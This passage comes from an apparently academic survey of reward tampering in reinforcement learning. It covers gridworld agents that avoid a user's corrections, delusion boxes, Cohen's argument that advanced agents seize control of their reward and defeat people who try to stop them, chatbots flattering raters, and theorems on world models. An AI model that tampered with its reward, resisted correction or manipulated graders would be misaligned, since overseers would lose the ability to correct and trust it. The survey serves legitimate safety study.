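Here $m$ is the last time step, and the sums differ only in the subscript of $\Theta$. Under the original parameters, flipping the rock parameter and collecting everything is worth −1 per step and collecting only the diamond is worth 1, so the second agent leaves the tile alone. It might prefer different current parameters, but it can't change the current ones because they are already set when it acts.

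The remedy requires query access, meaning the agent can work out what reward the current function would give any state, including states it has never visited. In the gridworld, designers can provide this by giving the agent the formula and telling it which tiles hold the parameters. The standard agent doesn't need to know which tiles those are.

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter report an experiment in a version of the gridworld where the agent changes the reward function by pushing a word around. A standard agent quickly learned to tamper, but a current-reward-function agent did not. The latter received less reward but was much better at collecting diamonds. It was model-free, meaning it learned values without learning to predict the next state. It had one value function for the number of diamonds in the goal area and another for the number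 of rocks, and the reward function's current parameter determined which one it maximized. The agent didn't have to discover how its reward function worked, because the programmers had built the relevant facts into its design.

An agent whose reward function can be changed needs some assumption about its own later actions. If the reward function changes, the agent will start pursuing something else and may undo its earlier work. This problem is called time-inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent predicts these changes and plans for them. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will serve the present reward function.

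The revised gridworld includes a user who can correct the reward function, whose initial parameters mistakenly reward rocks. The TI-considering agent avoids the user and gathers rocks, because after a correction it would gather diamonds, which is worse by its present parameters. In a causal influence diagram, a path runs from its present action through the later reward function to its later actions, and from there to the reward as calculated by the present function. The TI-ignoring agent's model of the future lacks this path, so it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds once the user has corrected the parameters.

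Resisting correction therefore takes more modelling than accepting it. The TI-considering agent has to predict how the user would change the reward parameters and how the agent itself would behave after the change. Its algorithm works backwards from the last time step and finds the best action for every combination of state and reward parameter. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't need to predict future parameters.

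*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) had already drawn a similar distinction for agents that can rewrite themselves. In one example, a chess program finds that it can type a command into its text interface to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A "hedonistic" agent judges the future by its future utility function, so it does best by issuing the command. A "realistic" agent, the forerunner of the TI-considering one, predicts that it would then play worse chess, so it refrains. An "ignorant" agent plans as if rewriting itself would not affect its later choices, so it is indifferent and may damage itself by accident. The paper concludes that an agent protects its goals only if it can anticipate the consequences of modifying itself and judges them by its current goals.

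This is a good argument that some agents need a model of their own reward process, but it applies only where the agent could damage that process and nobody else will protect or repair it. A TI-ignoring agent might walk across a tile that scrambles its parameters because it lies on the shortest route. In a gridworld without such a tile, the agent doesn't need to know what changes the parameters.

An agent can also know that its reward function may change and still ignore this when planning. The 2016 paper notes that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still plan in the ignorant way. In the 2019 paper, Everitt and colleagues imagine a TI-ignoring agent that can start a diamond-making process which is very hard to stop. The agent may understand the user well enough to predict that anything over a million diamonds would be harmful, but it starts the process anyway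 because its present reward function counts diamonds. A researcher who found a detailed model of the user inside a system could not conclude from this alone that the system would resist correction.

The opposite mistake is also possible. Because reward functions do change, an agent that learns an accurate model of the world may become TI-considering without anyone intending it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, may lead to TI-considering behaviour, while Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best next action, may lead to TI-ignoring behaviour.

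### Learning what the user intends

Both kinds of current-reward-function agent use their present reward function as the standard, even if it is wrong. A direct-learning agent instead tries to maximize the intended reward function, which it does not know, and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the gridworld, it visits the user to learn.

To infer what the user wants from feedback, the agent needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each possible piece of feedback for each thing the user might want. In the 2019 paper's numerical example, a user wants either rocks or diamonds, with equal probability. An expert always reports the user's wish truthfully, and a fool always says "rock". The agent starts with a report from the expert that the user wants diamonds, and it has two actions left. An attempt to gather a rock always succeeds, while an attempt to gather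 a diamond succeeds one time in four. The implemented reward function gives a reward of 1 for gathering whichever item the latest report named.

Two attempts at a diamond earn 0.5 on average. Visiting the fool and then gathering a rock earns 1, so the standard agent visits the fool. The direct-learning agent values that plan at 0, because the expert has told it that the user wants diamonds and the fool's report is uninformative under its likelihood.

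The agent's choice depends on the likelihood it uses. Suppose it wrongly treats the expert's reports as uninformative too. It then still considers rocks and diamonds equally likely to be what is rewarded, so a rock is worth 0.5 on average and an attempt at a diamond is worth 0.125. The agent therefore gathers rocks, even though the expert has told it the truth.

If the likelihood is right, the agent can't expect to push its own beliefs in a direction it would find convenient. For any policy $\pi$ and any possible intention $\theta$,

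$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,P(\Theta_*=\theta\mid\text{states and feedback})\,\big|\,\pi\,\big]=P(\Theta_*=\theta),$$

where $\Theta_*$ is the intended reward parameter. Before the agent hears from the expert, the probability of "diamond" is 0.5. The report will move it to 0 or 1, but the average of the two is still 0.5. To plan correctly, the agent must predict what it would learn along every path it considers. Everitt and colleagues warn that a programmer might be tempted to have it form a best guess from past feedback and plan with that guess. The result would be a TI-ignoring agent.

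A counterfactual agent instead judges the future by the reward function that the user would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed safe policy. If the safe policy never visits the fool, the fool's report has no effect on that reward function, and the agent gains nothing by asking for it. But the agent has to infer the user's intentions from what actually happened and then predict what the user would have done under the safe policy.

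Both designs can ignore a correction that the user wants to make. A direct-learning agent does this if it wrongly judges the correction uninformative, and a counterfactual agent does it if the user would not have made the correction under the safe policy. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest making such agents TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so that the user can switch off learning if it goes wrong.

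### The assumptions behind the remedies

The results for current-reward-function agents depend on three assumptions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. Suppose a trader can read the agent's code and will deal only with agents that are rewarded for keeping promises. The agent could then get more of what it currently values by changing its reward function. Everitt and colleagues mention this kind of case, in which programs read each other's code before making contracts.

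The reward function must also be uninformative about the state. If a user sets the parameters according to where the diamonds are, and the agent can't see the diamonds, then the later parameters are a useful signal of their location, so even a TI-ignoring agent could have a reason to influence the parameters, or at least to make sure they remain informative.

Finally, rewards must be state-based, meaning the present function evaluates the ordinary state and not the later reward parameters. If it rewarded high parameters, an agent that judged the future by its present function would have a direct reason to raise them. Punishing the agent for any change would also break this assumption. The 2016 paper considers penalizing self-modification and argues against it, since some changes are useful, such as a rewrite that makes the agent faster without altering its behaviour.

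### What each design has to predict

The appendix to the reward tampering paper gives an algorithm for each design, and the inputs are a fair guide to what each agent needs:

| Design | What the algorithm requires |
|---|---|
| Standard | Predictions of future reward |
| TI-considering | Predictions of future states and reward parameters; the present reward function |
| TI-ignoring | Predictions of future states; the present reward function |
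| Direct-learning | Predictions of states and feedback for each possible intention; a prior over intentions |
| Counterfactual | Predictions of states and reward functions for each possible intention; a prior over intentions; a safe policy |

Everitt and colleagues ask which designs have an incentive to tamper and don't draw a general conclusion about modelling. But their algorithms imply that removing the incentive to tamper need not remove the need to model the reward process. The standard agent, which does tamper, can work by predicting reward alone. The direct-learning and counterfactual agents avoid tampering by using a much richer model of the user. Only the TI-ignoring agent avoids tampering while needing less, because it must be able to apply its present reward function but need not predict what could change it.

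The table describes algorithms that plan explicitly. A system trained in a single gridworld could instead learn the habit of going to the user's tile first, much as the chatbot learned only two rules about stamps. Its behaviour would look like direct learning even though it contained no likelihood.

### Tampering with the inputs

Ring and Orseau introduced the idea of input tampering in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) with a thought experiment about a "delusion box", which is any mechanism that lets an agent modify its observations before it receives them. Each action has two parts, one that acts on the environment and one that programs the box. Reward arrives as part of the observation, so a reinforcement-learning agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

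Ring and Orseau also work out how confident the agent has to be that the box exists. Let $P$ be the probability it assigns to this, and let $\bar r$ be its expected reward if the box exists and it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least $P$. Not using it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, on the generous assumption that the agent would otherwise get the maximum reward in a world without a box. The agent therefore uses the box at the latest when

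$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If $\bar r$ is 0.5, a probability just above two thirds is enough. The agent needs to learn that some actions lead to a reward of 1, but not that those actions corrupt a sensor.

Of the four kinds of agent that Ring and Orseau consider, only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box, because the box would cut it off from the complex environment it is trying to learn about. They also consider an environment that can rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case, where the only alternative program always gets zero reward, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its own code. It no longer needs to model the task it was built for, but it has a strong reason to model anything that might alter its program.

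Everitt and colleagues added a version of the box to the rocks and diamonds environment. The agent sees only four tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view, as if taping small pictures to a camera lens. It gets the highest observed reward by covering all four tiles with fakes and then going to the goal area. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent has some reason not to do this if it shares its camera with the reward function, because the fakes would hide information it needs. That reason disappears if the reward function has its own camera.

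The remedy for reward function tampering doesn't carry over easily to tampering with the function's inputs. Designers can give an agent query access to a reward function because it is usually a program they wrote, but they can't simply do the same for the relationship between the world and a camera image, which is far more complicated. A reward function that looked at the agent's whole history could solve the problem in principle, for example by rewarding the agent only if it takes one step up, moves right, then stops. But designers who knew the right sequence of moves could program it directly.

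Everitt and colleagues credit Hibbard with a more practical proposal, to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. The agent then gets no reward for diamonds it believes are fake. Hibbard also proves, in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), that an agent won't choose to change its utility function if it evaluates the change by its present one, so it won't reintroduce the delusion by making such a change.

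An agent with belief-based rewards must model more than one that tampers with its observations. An agent that covers its camera lens with fake diamonds can treat all diamonds alike, but one with belief-based rewards must distinguish the real ones, so it must keep track of what it has done to its camera. Everitt and colleagues argue that ordinary training could produce such beliefs. In their gridworld, attempting to add a fifth fake clears the view, so an agent that has to predict future observations has a reason to remember where the real diamonds are. The reward function must also be able to interpret the agent's beliefs. If one version of the agent's model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version represents it as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function would encourage opposite behaviour.

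The web page *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the proposal needs an accurate model of the environment, but argues that an agent without one would have simpler and more serious problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. This is only partly convincing, because an agent could be excellent at recognizing pistols and still be wrong about whether its own camera is working.

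*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) provides some experimental evidence. Its method is a practical way to judge the future by present values. When the agent receives a reward that differs noticeably from its prediction, the program makes two copies of the learner and trains one with the new experience and one without it. It then scores both policies with the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score.

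In their version of rocks and diamonds, a switch raises the observed reward for a rock from −1 to 10. An ordinary learner exploited the switch, while an agent with the new method performed about as well as one trained on the true reward. The new agent did not have to represent the switch as part of a reward function, but it needed some initial experience from a version of the gridworld without the switch, so that its first estimates would favour diamonds. In another of their gridworlds, the method was no better than ordinary learning when the agent lacked this experience.

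Input tampering was harder to prevent. In the Tomato Watering task, the agent waters tomatoes that dry out at random, and a bucket makes every tile look like a watered tomato. The method worked only when it scored policies with a model of the world that tracked the real tomatoes. Opryshko and colleagues compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they are. The researchers supplied the model, so the experiment does not show whether an agent would learn one on its own.

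## The view that broad competence requires a model of the reward process

In several of the experiments described so far, researchers supplied the agent's model of its reward process. A stronger view is that a sufficiently competent agent would have to learn such a model anyway. To do well across many tasks and conditions, an agent must know how its world works, and the reward process is part of its world.

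The idea goes back to a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby, "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model ...". A regulator is anything that keeps a system within bounds, as a thermostat does with the temperature of a room. But the theorem is weaker than the title. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that it covers only regulators that are no more complex than necessary. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, add that the "model" is only a rule assigning an action to each state of the system, and the rule can be trivial. Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers every good regulator, in which an observer can consistently interpret the regulator's internal states as beliefs that it updates in response to what it senses. However, these beliefs depend on choices the observer makes,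 and they too can be trivial. Neither version gives much reason to expect a chatbot to contain information about its raters.

### Doing well when conditions change

Richens and Everitt offer a more precise theorem about an agent that has to make the same decision in many versions of one environment. Each version changes some of the variables in a causal influence diagram, for example by fixing a variable at one value, either always or with some probability. The agent is told what changed and must choose well without retraining.

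Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent chooses optimally after every change of this kind, then in almost all such problems its choices determine the full causal model of the variables upstream of the utility. A researcher who knows the utility function can use those choices to work out which variables affect which others, and with what probabilities, even for variables the agent never observes. If the agent has some regret, the researcher gets an approximate model, and for small regret the error grows in proportion to the regret.

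The proof uses the point at which the agent switches from one action to another. In the office with strict and lenient raters, suppose a proportion $p$ are strict and the chatbot cannot tell which kind it faces. The developers then tell it that, with probability $q$, the office will replace its rater with a lenient one. The chance of a strict rater falls to $(1-q)p$. With the scores used earlier, careful and flattering answers do equally well when $(1-q)p=\tfrac13$, and the best policy switches to flattery at that point. A researcher who raises $q$ from zero and finds that the chatbot switches at $q=\tfrac13$ can conclude that $p=\tfrac12$. If the chatbot's regret could be as high as 0.05, it might switch anywhere between about $q=0.27$ and $q=0.4$, and the researcher's estimate of $p$ would fall between about 0.45 and 0.56.

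Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have received a particular treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them by making random decisions. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases cause symptoms.

This is a strong result for the present question because the reward process causes the reward. If tiredness makes raters strict, for example, both tiredness and strictness affect the score. A chatbot with low regret under every change to those variables would have a policy that encodes how they work.

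The theorem assumes a known, fixed utility function, so it does not directly cover changes to the scoring rule. Treating the reward parameter from the previous section as an environment variable can avoid this limitation, because the parameter is then one of the variables upstream of the reward.

Richens and Everitt also assume that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, which rules out influencing a rater. They expected that others could remove this restriction, and *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with doing so in 2025. The requirement of low regret under every change is harder to relax. A chatbot that does well only with the kinds of rater it is likely to meet might encode much less. Richens and Everitt expect that such an agent would still reveal some causal knowledge, but not the complete model.

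### Doing well at many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent given different goals in the same environment. The environment is an MDP without a reward function or discount factor. The agent receives a goal, such as reaching one state and then another, and chooses actions based on the goal and what has happened so far. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence of subgoals.

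The agent does not have to be perfect. It has a failure rate of at most $\delta$ if, for every goal up to a given depth,

$$P(\text{success}\mid\pi)\ \geq\ (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'}P(\text{success}\mid\pi').$$

Let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The main theorem states that anyone who can query the agent's policy can compute an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ with

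$$\big|\hat P_{ss'}(a)-P_{ss'}(a)\big|\ \leq\ \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,\big(1-P_{ss'}(a)\big)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For a transition with probability 0.5, a goal depth of 101 and no failures, the error is at most about 0.07. With a failure rate of 0.5, the bound is still only 0.1. An agent can therefore fail at half of what is achievable and still have a policy that contains a fairly accurate model, provided it can handle long sequences of subgoals.

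The bound is less informative about rare events. If an event's probability is 0.01, the depth is 101 and the agent never fails, the permitted error is about 0.014, which is larger than the probability. Richens and colleagues accept that an agent does not have to learn some low-probability transitions. This matters for reward processes because the event that makes tampering possible, such as a scoring program crashing and leaving a file open, might be rare.

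Suppose a joke makes a strict rater lenient 30% of the time, and the rater eventually becomes strict again. A researcher queries the agent by offering it two ways to succeed. Both involve telling the joke to a strict rater ten times, but the joke must work at most $r$ times in one and more than $r$ times in the other. Each option begins with a different action, so the agent's first action shows which one it is pursuing.

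When $r$ is 2, the joke has a 62% chance of working more than $r$ times, so an optimal agent pursues that outcome. When $r$ is 3, the joke has a 65% chance of working at most $r$ times, so the agent switches to pursuing that instead. The researcher can infer from the switch at 3 that the joke works between about 26% and 36% of the time, and more repetitions would narrow the range. The agent has to be good at judging which outcome is more likely, but the researcher never asks it for a probability.

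Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, and the theorem guarantees nothing useful for such agents. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals. So the link between competence and recoverable information doesn't seem to depend on competence at every goal, at least in a small environment.

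The argument depends on the agent having goals that extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals about the next state, its policy places no useful bound on any transition probability. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

Much chatbot training has this form, with one response and one score per episode. The 2025 theorem therefore gives no reason to think that such a chatbot encodes how its raters behave, however high its scores. The 2024 theorem might give one, because it concerns a single decision, but only if the chatbot performs well when the raters change.

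### Randomness, hidden states and memory

The 2025 proof assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but an agent that acts at random must have a failure rate below one half. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between "at most $r$" and "more than $r$" would succeed half the time whatever $r$ was, so its choices would reveal nothing.

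Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. A researcher could ask the agent to make the joke either work once or fail several times in a row. If the joke works 30% of the time, one success is less likely than three failures in a row (0.30 against 0.34) but more likely than four (0.24). The agent's choices in these two cases place the probability between about 0.28 and 0.32.

The result for hidden states is surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The agent can move at random until it happens to have taken the relevant action in the relevant state often enough. It needs to judge only at the beginning which outcome is more likely. Cifuentes notes that such an agent could achieve a goal without knowing it.

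This works because the goals refer to the true state of the environment. Cifuentes points out that if they refer only to what the agent observes, an optimal agent need not know the underlying world. This is a serious problem for the argument about reward, because a goal like "get a displayed score of 1" refers to an observation, unlike "make the rater lenient", which refers to a hidden state. To get the displayed score, an agent needs to know only how its actions change what it sees.

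Yamin and colleagues study an agent that is not told how conditions have changed and must infer the change from experience and store what it learns in memory. They prove that if two versions of the environment require different actions in the same state, an agent that is nearly optimal in both must usually have different memories in each version when it reaches that state. The result assumes that any nearly optimal policy has a reasonable chance of reaching the state, and that choosing the wrong action there substantially reduces reward.

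Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with ForkWorld, a small grid in which a corridor leads to a fork and the agent must go up or down to reach its goal. In one version, the controls for up and down are swapped. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, which is worse than committing to one direction at random, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Agents with memory succeeded between 75% and 88% of the time. Yamin and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. The classifier did no better than chance when the agent first reached the fork, but it was right at least 97% of the time after an agent with memory had tried one direction and come back.

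Hidden graders could have the same effect as hidden controls. Suppose two graders prefer different answers to the same question, and earlier exchanges show which one is present. An agent that does well with both must remember something that differs between them. Yamin and colleagues assume that the same mechanism produces the reward in every version of the environment. This seems to exclude the case of two graders, unless the displayed score is treated as part of the state, with a fixed rule that a higher score is worth more. The graders then differ in which answers lead to which displayed scores, which counts as a difference in how the environment behaves.

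Even so, the theorem requires only that the agent's memories differ. The running count of signs that a rater is lenient, described earlier, would meet this requirement. If a chatbot never sees its scores or any other clue about which grader it has, it cannot tell the graders apart. No policy is then nearly optimal for both, so the theorem does not apply.

### From world models to graders

These theorems can be used to argue that broad competence requires a model of the reward process. Different graders score a general-purpose AI system on different kinds of work. A test suite might check its code, a panel of teachers might rate its essays, and doctors might rate its medical advice. Graders sometimes disagree about which answer is best, even for the same prompt, so a system with low regret across all of them must respond to their differences. Changes in the graders are then among the changes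 that Richens and Everitt's theorem covers, and the system's policy must encode how the graders' characteristics affect the score. If the system also has long-term goals involving the graders, such as keeping a client satisfied for a year, the 2025 theorem implies that its policy also encodes how its actions change the graders.

The argument is sound if its premises hold, whatever the system's architecture or training method. But the premises are hard to satisfy. First, the graders must differ in ways that change which action is best. The view that modelling depends on the structure of the decision has the same requirement.

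The competence also has to concern the graders. The proof of the 2025 theorem recovers each transition using goals about that transition, so to recover the effect of jokes on raters, a researcher has to set goals about telling jokes to raters. A system could be excellent at writing proofs but very bad at influencing people, and the theorem would then imply nothing about its knowledge of raters. Concluding that a system must know how to manipulate its graders therefore requires assuming that it is already good at tasks that involve manipulating them.

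Another gap is that the environment in the 2025 theorem contains no reward function. The theorem covers the reward process only if the researcher includes it in the state, much as with value equivalence. If the state description leaves out raters' moods, an agent that achieves every goal in that description may still fail at goals about those moods.

The theorem also does not cover an agent trained for one fixed reward. A program that plays a video game very well may be useless at any other goal in the same game, such as visiting every room twice in a given order. Letcher and colleagues' result on value estimates has the same limitation.

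The 2025 theorem also requires that the agent can get from any state to any other state. Irreversible tampering violates this condition. If an agent permanently overwrites its scoring program, it can't return to the original state for the repeated trials that the proof relies on.

This gap may be easier to repair than the others. A researcher could ask the agent to choose between attempting the irreversible change once and taking a gamble with known odds. If an optimal agent chose the attempt over a 40% gamble but not over a 50% gamble, the attempt's chance of success would be between 40% and 50%. Richens and colleagues expect that tasks other than the ones in their proof would also suffice. But the agent would still need to be competent at goals that include tampering.

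### Information that a policy contains

If all these premises hold, a researcher can recover a model of the graders by querying the system's policy. Does it follow that the system has such a model?

Richens and colleagues say their theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model. The theorem establishes that the policy and the model contain the same information. They say it does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

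The chatbot that switched to flattery at $q=\tfrac13$ shows how little this can require. Its policy could be a single rule, to flatter if the chance of a replacement rater is above one third. The researcher used this threshold and the table of scores to calculate that half the raters were strict, but the chatbot need not contain that number or any representation of a rater.

A further test could show whether the chatbot contains a separate estimate of the proportion of strict raters or only a rule for when to switch. Suppose lenient raters start giving flattery 0.7 instead of 0.9, and the developers tell the chatbot so. The best switching point moves from $q=0.33$ to about $q=0.54$. A chatbot with the separate estimate could calculate the new threshold immediately, while one with only the rule would keep switching at $q=0.33$ until further training changed the rule. The 2024 theorem doesn't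 imply that the chatbot would pass this test, because the theorem excludes changes to the utility function.

Defenders of the necessity view could reply that a list of separate rules is unrealistic for a system with very broad abilities. Cifuentes notes that the number of possible goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth, so no physical system could store an answer to each one. A system that handled them all would need a compact way to generate answers, and a model of the world is an obvious candidate. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on memory limits that are not part of the theorems. It is also much weaker if the system only has to handle the few kinds of grader used in training.

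### Testing where the reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, give a different argument that requires neither a large set of goals nor reversible actions. They consider an idealized agent that learns about its goal from what it observes. When people send it a large reward to indicate that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward itself satisfied them. They argue that no observation can refute this conclusion.

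In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a thought experiment. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number from the image and passes it to the agent as its reward. One hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and another is that it equals the number the camera records. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, both hypotheses fit all the agent's past rewards equally well.

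The agent can test its hypotheses about the reward by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the paper, which refutes the hypothesis about the box. An agent that plans to maximize reward then has a reason to control what the camera sees.

Whether the test is worthwhile depends on how long the agent expects to keep receiving rewards. Suppose it gets 0.7 per step by improving the world, would get 1 per step by controlling the camera's view if the camera hypothesis is true, and gives that hypothesis a probability of 1%. Testing then brings an expected gain of 0.003 for each remaining step. If the test uses up 1 unit of reward, the expected gain exceeds that loss only when more than about 333 steps remain, so an agent that cares only about its next five rewards should not run the test.

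In the interview, Cohen sets out six assumptions behind the argument:

- a sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a person would;
- it plans rationally under uncertainty and takes the value of information into account;
- it does not consider the camera hypothesis far less plausible than the box hypothesis from the outset;
- experiments are cheap compared with what the agent could gain;
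- its range of actions is rich enough that some way of securing control over its reward probably exists;
- it can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it, if winning is possible.

An article in The Decoder presents the paper as arguing that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. The last two assumptions are needed to get from testing to that conclusion, but whether an agent must model its reward process depends only on the first four.

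Cohen accepts that some of these assumptions can fail. A chess program would probably find "I am rewarded for winning" far simpler than any hypothesis about a computer on planet Earth that evaluates its games, so it would have no reason to investigate. For an agent with a short horizon, experiments take up too much of the time it cares about. Cohen has also designed an agent that does not plan the way the argument assumes, but expects ordinary progress in reinforcement learning to produce agents that do.

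One of the interviewers suggests training the agent to reject the camera hypothesis by putting paper in front of the camera and telling the agent that the resulting rewards don't count. Cohen replies that the developers would need some signal for this, such as a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that the reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button, which would also fit the new data. Such training might still make the camera hypothesis more complicated and so less plausible to the agent. Cohen considers this worth investigating.

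In slides for a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx suggests that a reward signal is evidence about what is valuable, just as an image on the retina is evidence about an object's distance. A manufactured reward is then like an optical illusion, which an agent can discount once it knows the cause. If this is right, an agent could discover that it can control the camera and still have no reason to do so. But Cohen and colleagues would say that no observation can establish that the reward was evidence of something else, so the agent would have to assume this from the start. De Font Reaulx's proposal also does not reduce the need for a model, because an agent has to know how a reward arose before it can dismiss it as manufactured.

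As a case for necessity, the argument is weakest in assuming that advanced agents form hypotheses about the origin of their reward, which is close to the conclusion it would have to support. Cohen defends the assumption with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, the agent must use its first few attempts at each game to work out what earns points. The example shows convincingly that the agent needs hypotheses about which events bring reward. But a player can discover that coins earn points without any theory of how the console adds up the score, so the example supports the need for reward prediction more than the need for a model of the reward process.

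Cohen argues that the difference becomes small for agents that do economically useful work. Such an agent may already need a detailed understanding of cameras and computers, so it could represent the camera hypothesis by adding little to what it knows. It would then plausibly consider the hypothesis, but that does not mean it must do so to perform well. If the agent cannot affect the camera, and the camera always reads the box correctly, the same actions are best under both hypotheses, and an agent that has never considered either can get just as much reward.

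## The view that reward shapes behaviour without being represented

Unlike Cohen's agent, which observes its reward and tries to infer what produced it, a chatbot trained by the basic method never observes a reward. The reward goes to the learning algorithm, which uses it to adjust the chatbot's weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs. Holders of the third view start from this fact and say that reward changes what an agent tends to do without requiring the agent to represent reward, let alone want it.

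Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because "reward" suggests something pleasant that the agent receives and wants more of. In one example, a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. Each press strengthens tendencies such as reaching for trash that appears in the middle of the robot's view, but it doesn't automatically create thoughts about the button.

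Others who hold the view compare reinforcement learning to breeding. If a breeder breeds only the dogs that sit on command, later generations will sit on command, even if no dog ever gets a biscuit for it. The comparison is imperfect, since the usual algorithms make many small changes to one network instead of choosing among many. But it distinguishes a process that favours some behaviour from an agent that expects something in return for it, and the phrase "the agent is rewarded" conflates the two.

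### The policy-gradient update

The claim is easiest to check for policy-gradient algorithms, which adjust a policy's weights directly. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the update for the simplest of them, REINFORCE, which in the notation used here is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,R_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $R_t$ is the return that followed action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The last factor is the direction in which a small change to the weights most increases the log-probability of that action. The return multiplies this direction, so a large return makes a large change. A negative return reverses the change and makes the action less likely (*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, 2025).

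Suppose a chatbot has a single weight $\theta$ and gives a careful answer with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and a flattering one otherwise. A REINFORCE update changes $\theta$ by the step size times the score times the derivative of the log-probability of the answer given. That derivative is $1-p$ after a careful answer and $-p$ after a flattering one. Suppose $p$ starts at 0.5 and the step size is 1. If a lenient rater scores a careful answer 0.4, the weight rises by 0.2 and $p$ rises to 0.55. If a strict rater scores the same answer 1, the weight rises by 0.5 and $p$ rises to 0.62. After the update, the algorithm can discard the score.

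A flattering answer that scores 0.9 also becomes more likely. What favours careful answers in the long run is the average change,

$$\alpha\,p(1-p)\,(0.7-0.45),$$

which is positive because careful answers score higher on average when nothing reveals the rater's type. Adding ten points to every score would not alter this average, so the finished chatbot need not contain any information about how high its scores were.

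The algorithm doesn't need a model of the raters either. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the probability of a whole episode as a product of the policy's probabilities and the environment's. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the environment's terms don't depend on $\theta$, so they disappear from the gradient.

This view needs two qualifications. First, many algorithms train a critic alongside the policy to predict the return, and the two networks often share layers. When they do, predicting reward shapes the features the policy uses, even though the policy receives no reward as input. Second, some agents, such as MuZero, predict reward in order to plan. Turner later added a note restricting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods.

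Turner also corrected one of the essay's original claims, that reward reinforces the computations that came before it, which is not true in general. The update makes an action more likely in a certain kind of situation, and which internal computations change depends on the network's existing weights. So the formula shows that the algorithm can work without a representation of reward, but it doesn't rule out that training strengthens one.

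### A table of good actions

The limiting case is a look-up table that lists every situation in training and the best action for each. For the office with reliable stamps, the table has two rows, one giving a careful answer for a blue stamp and the other a flattering answer for a yellow stamp. Unlike a table of average scores, it does not predict reward. It has zero regret on its training tasks but does not model the reward process in any of the three senses.

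A table listing an optimal action for each situation exists for any finite set of fully observed situations with a fixed reward function, so acting optimally on a fixed set of tasks doesn't require a representation of reward. But we can infer little from this about what training produces in practice. If prompts differ in thirty yes-or-no respects, the table needs over a billion rows, and it doesn't cover prompts that aren't listed. A neural network has to generalize from the situations it meets in training, and only experiments can establish how it does so.

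### CoinRun

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The agent saw only the pixels on the screen and trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels.

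The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles and reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the reward it was trained on.

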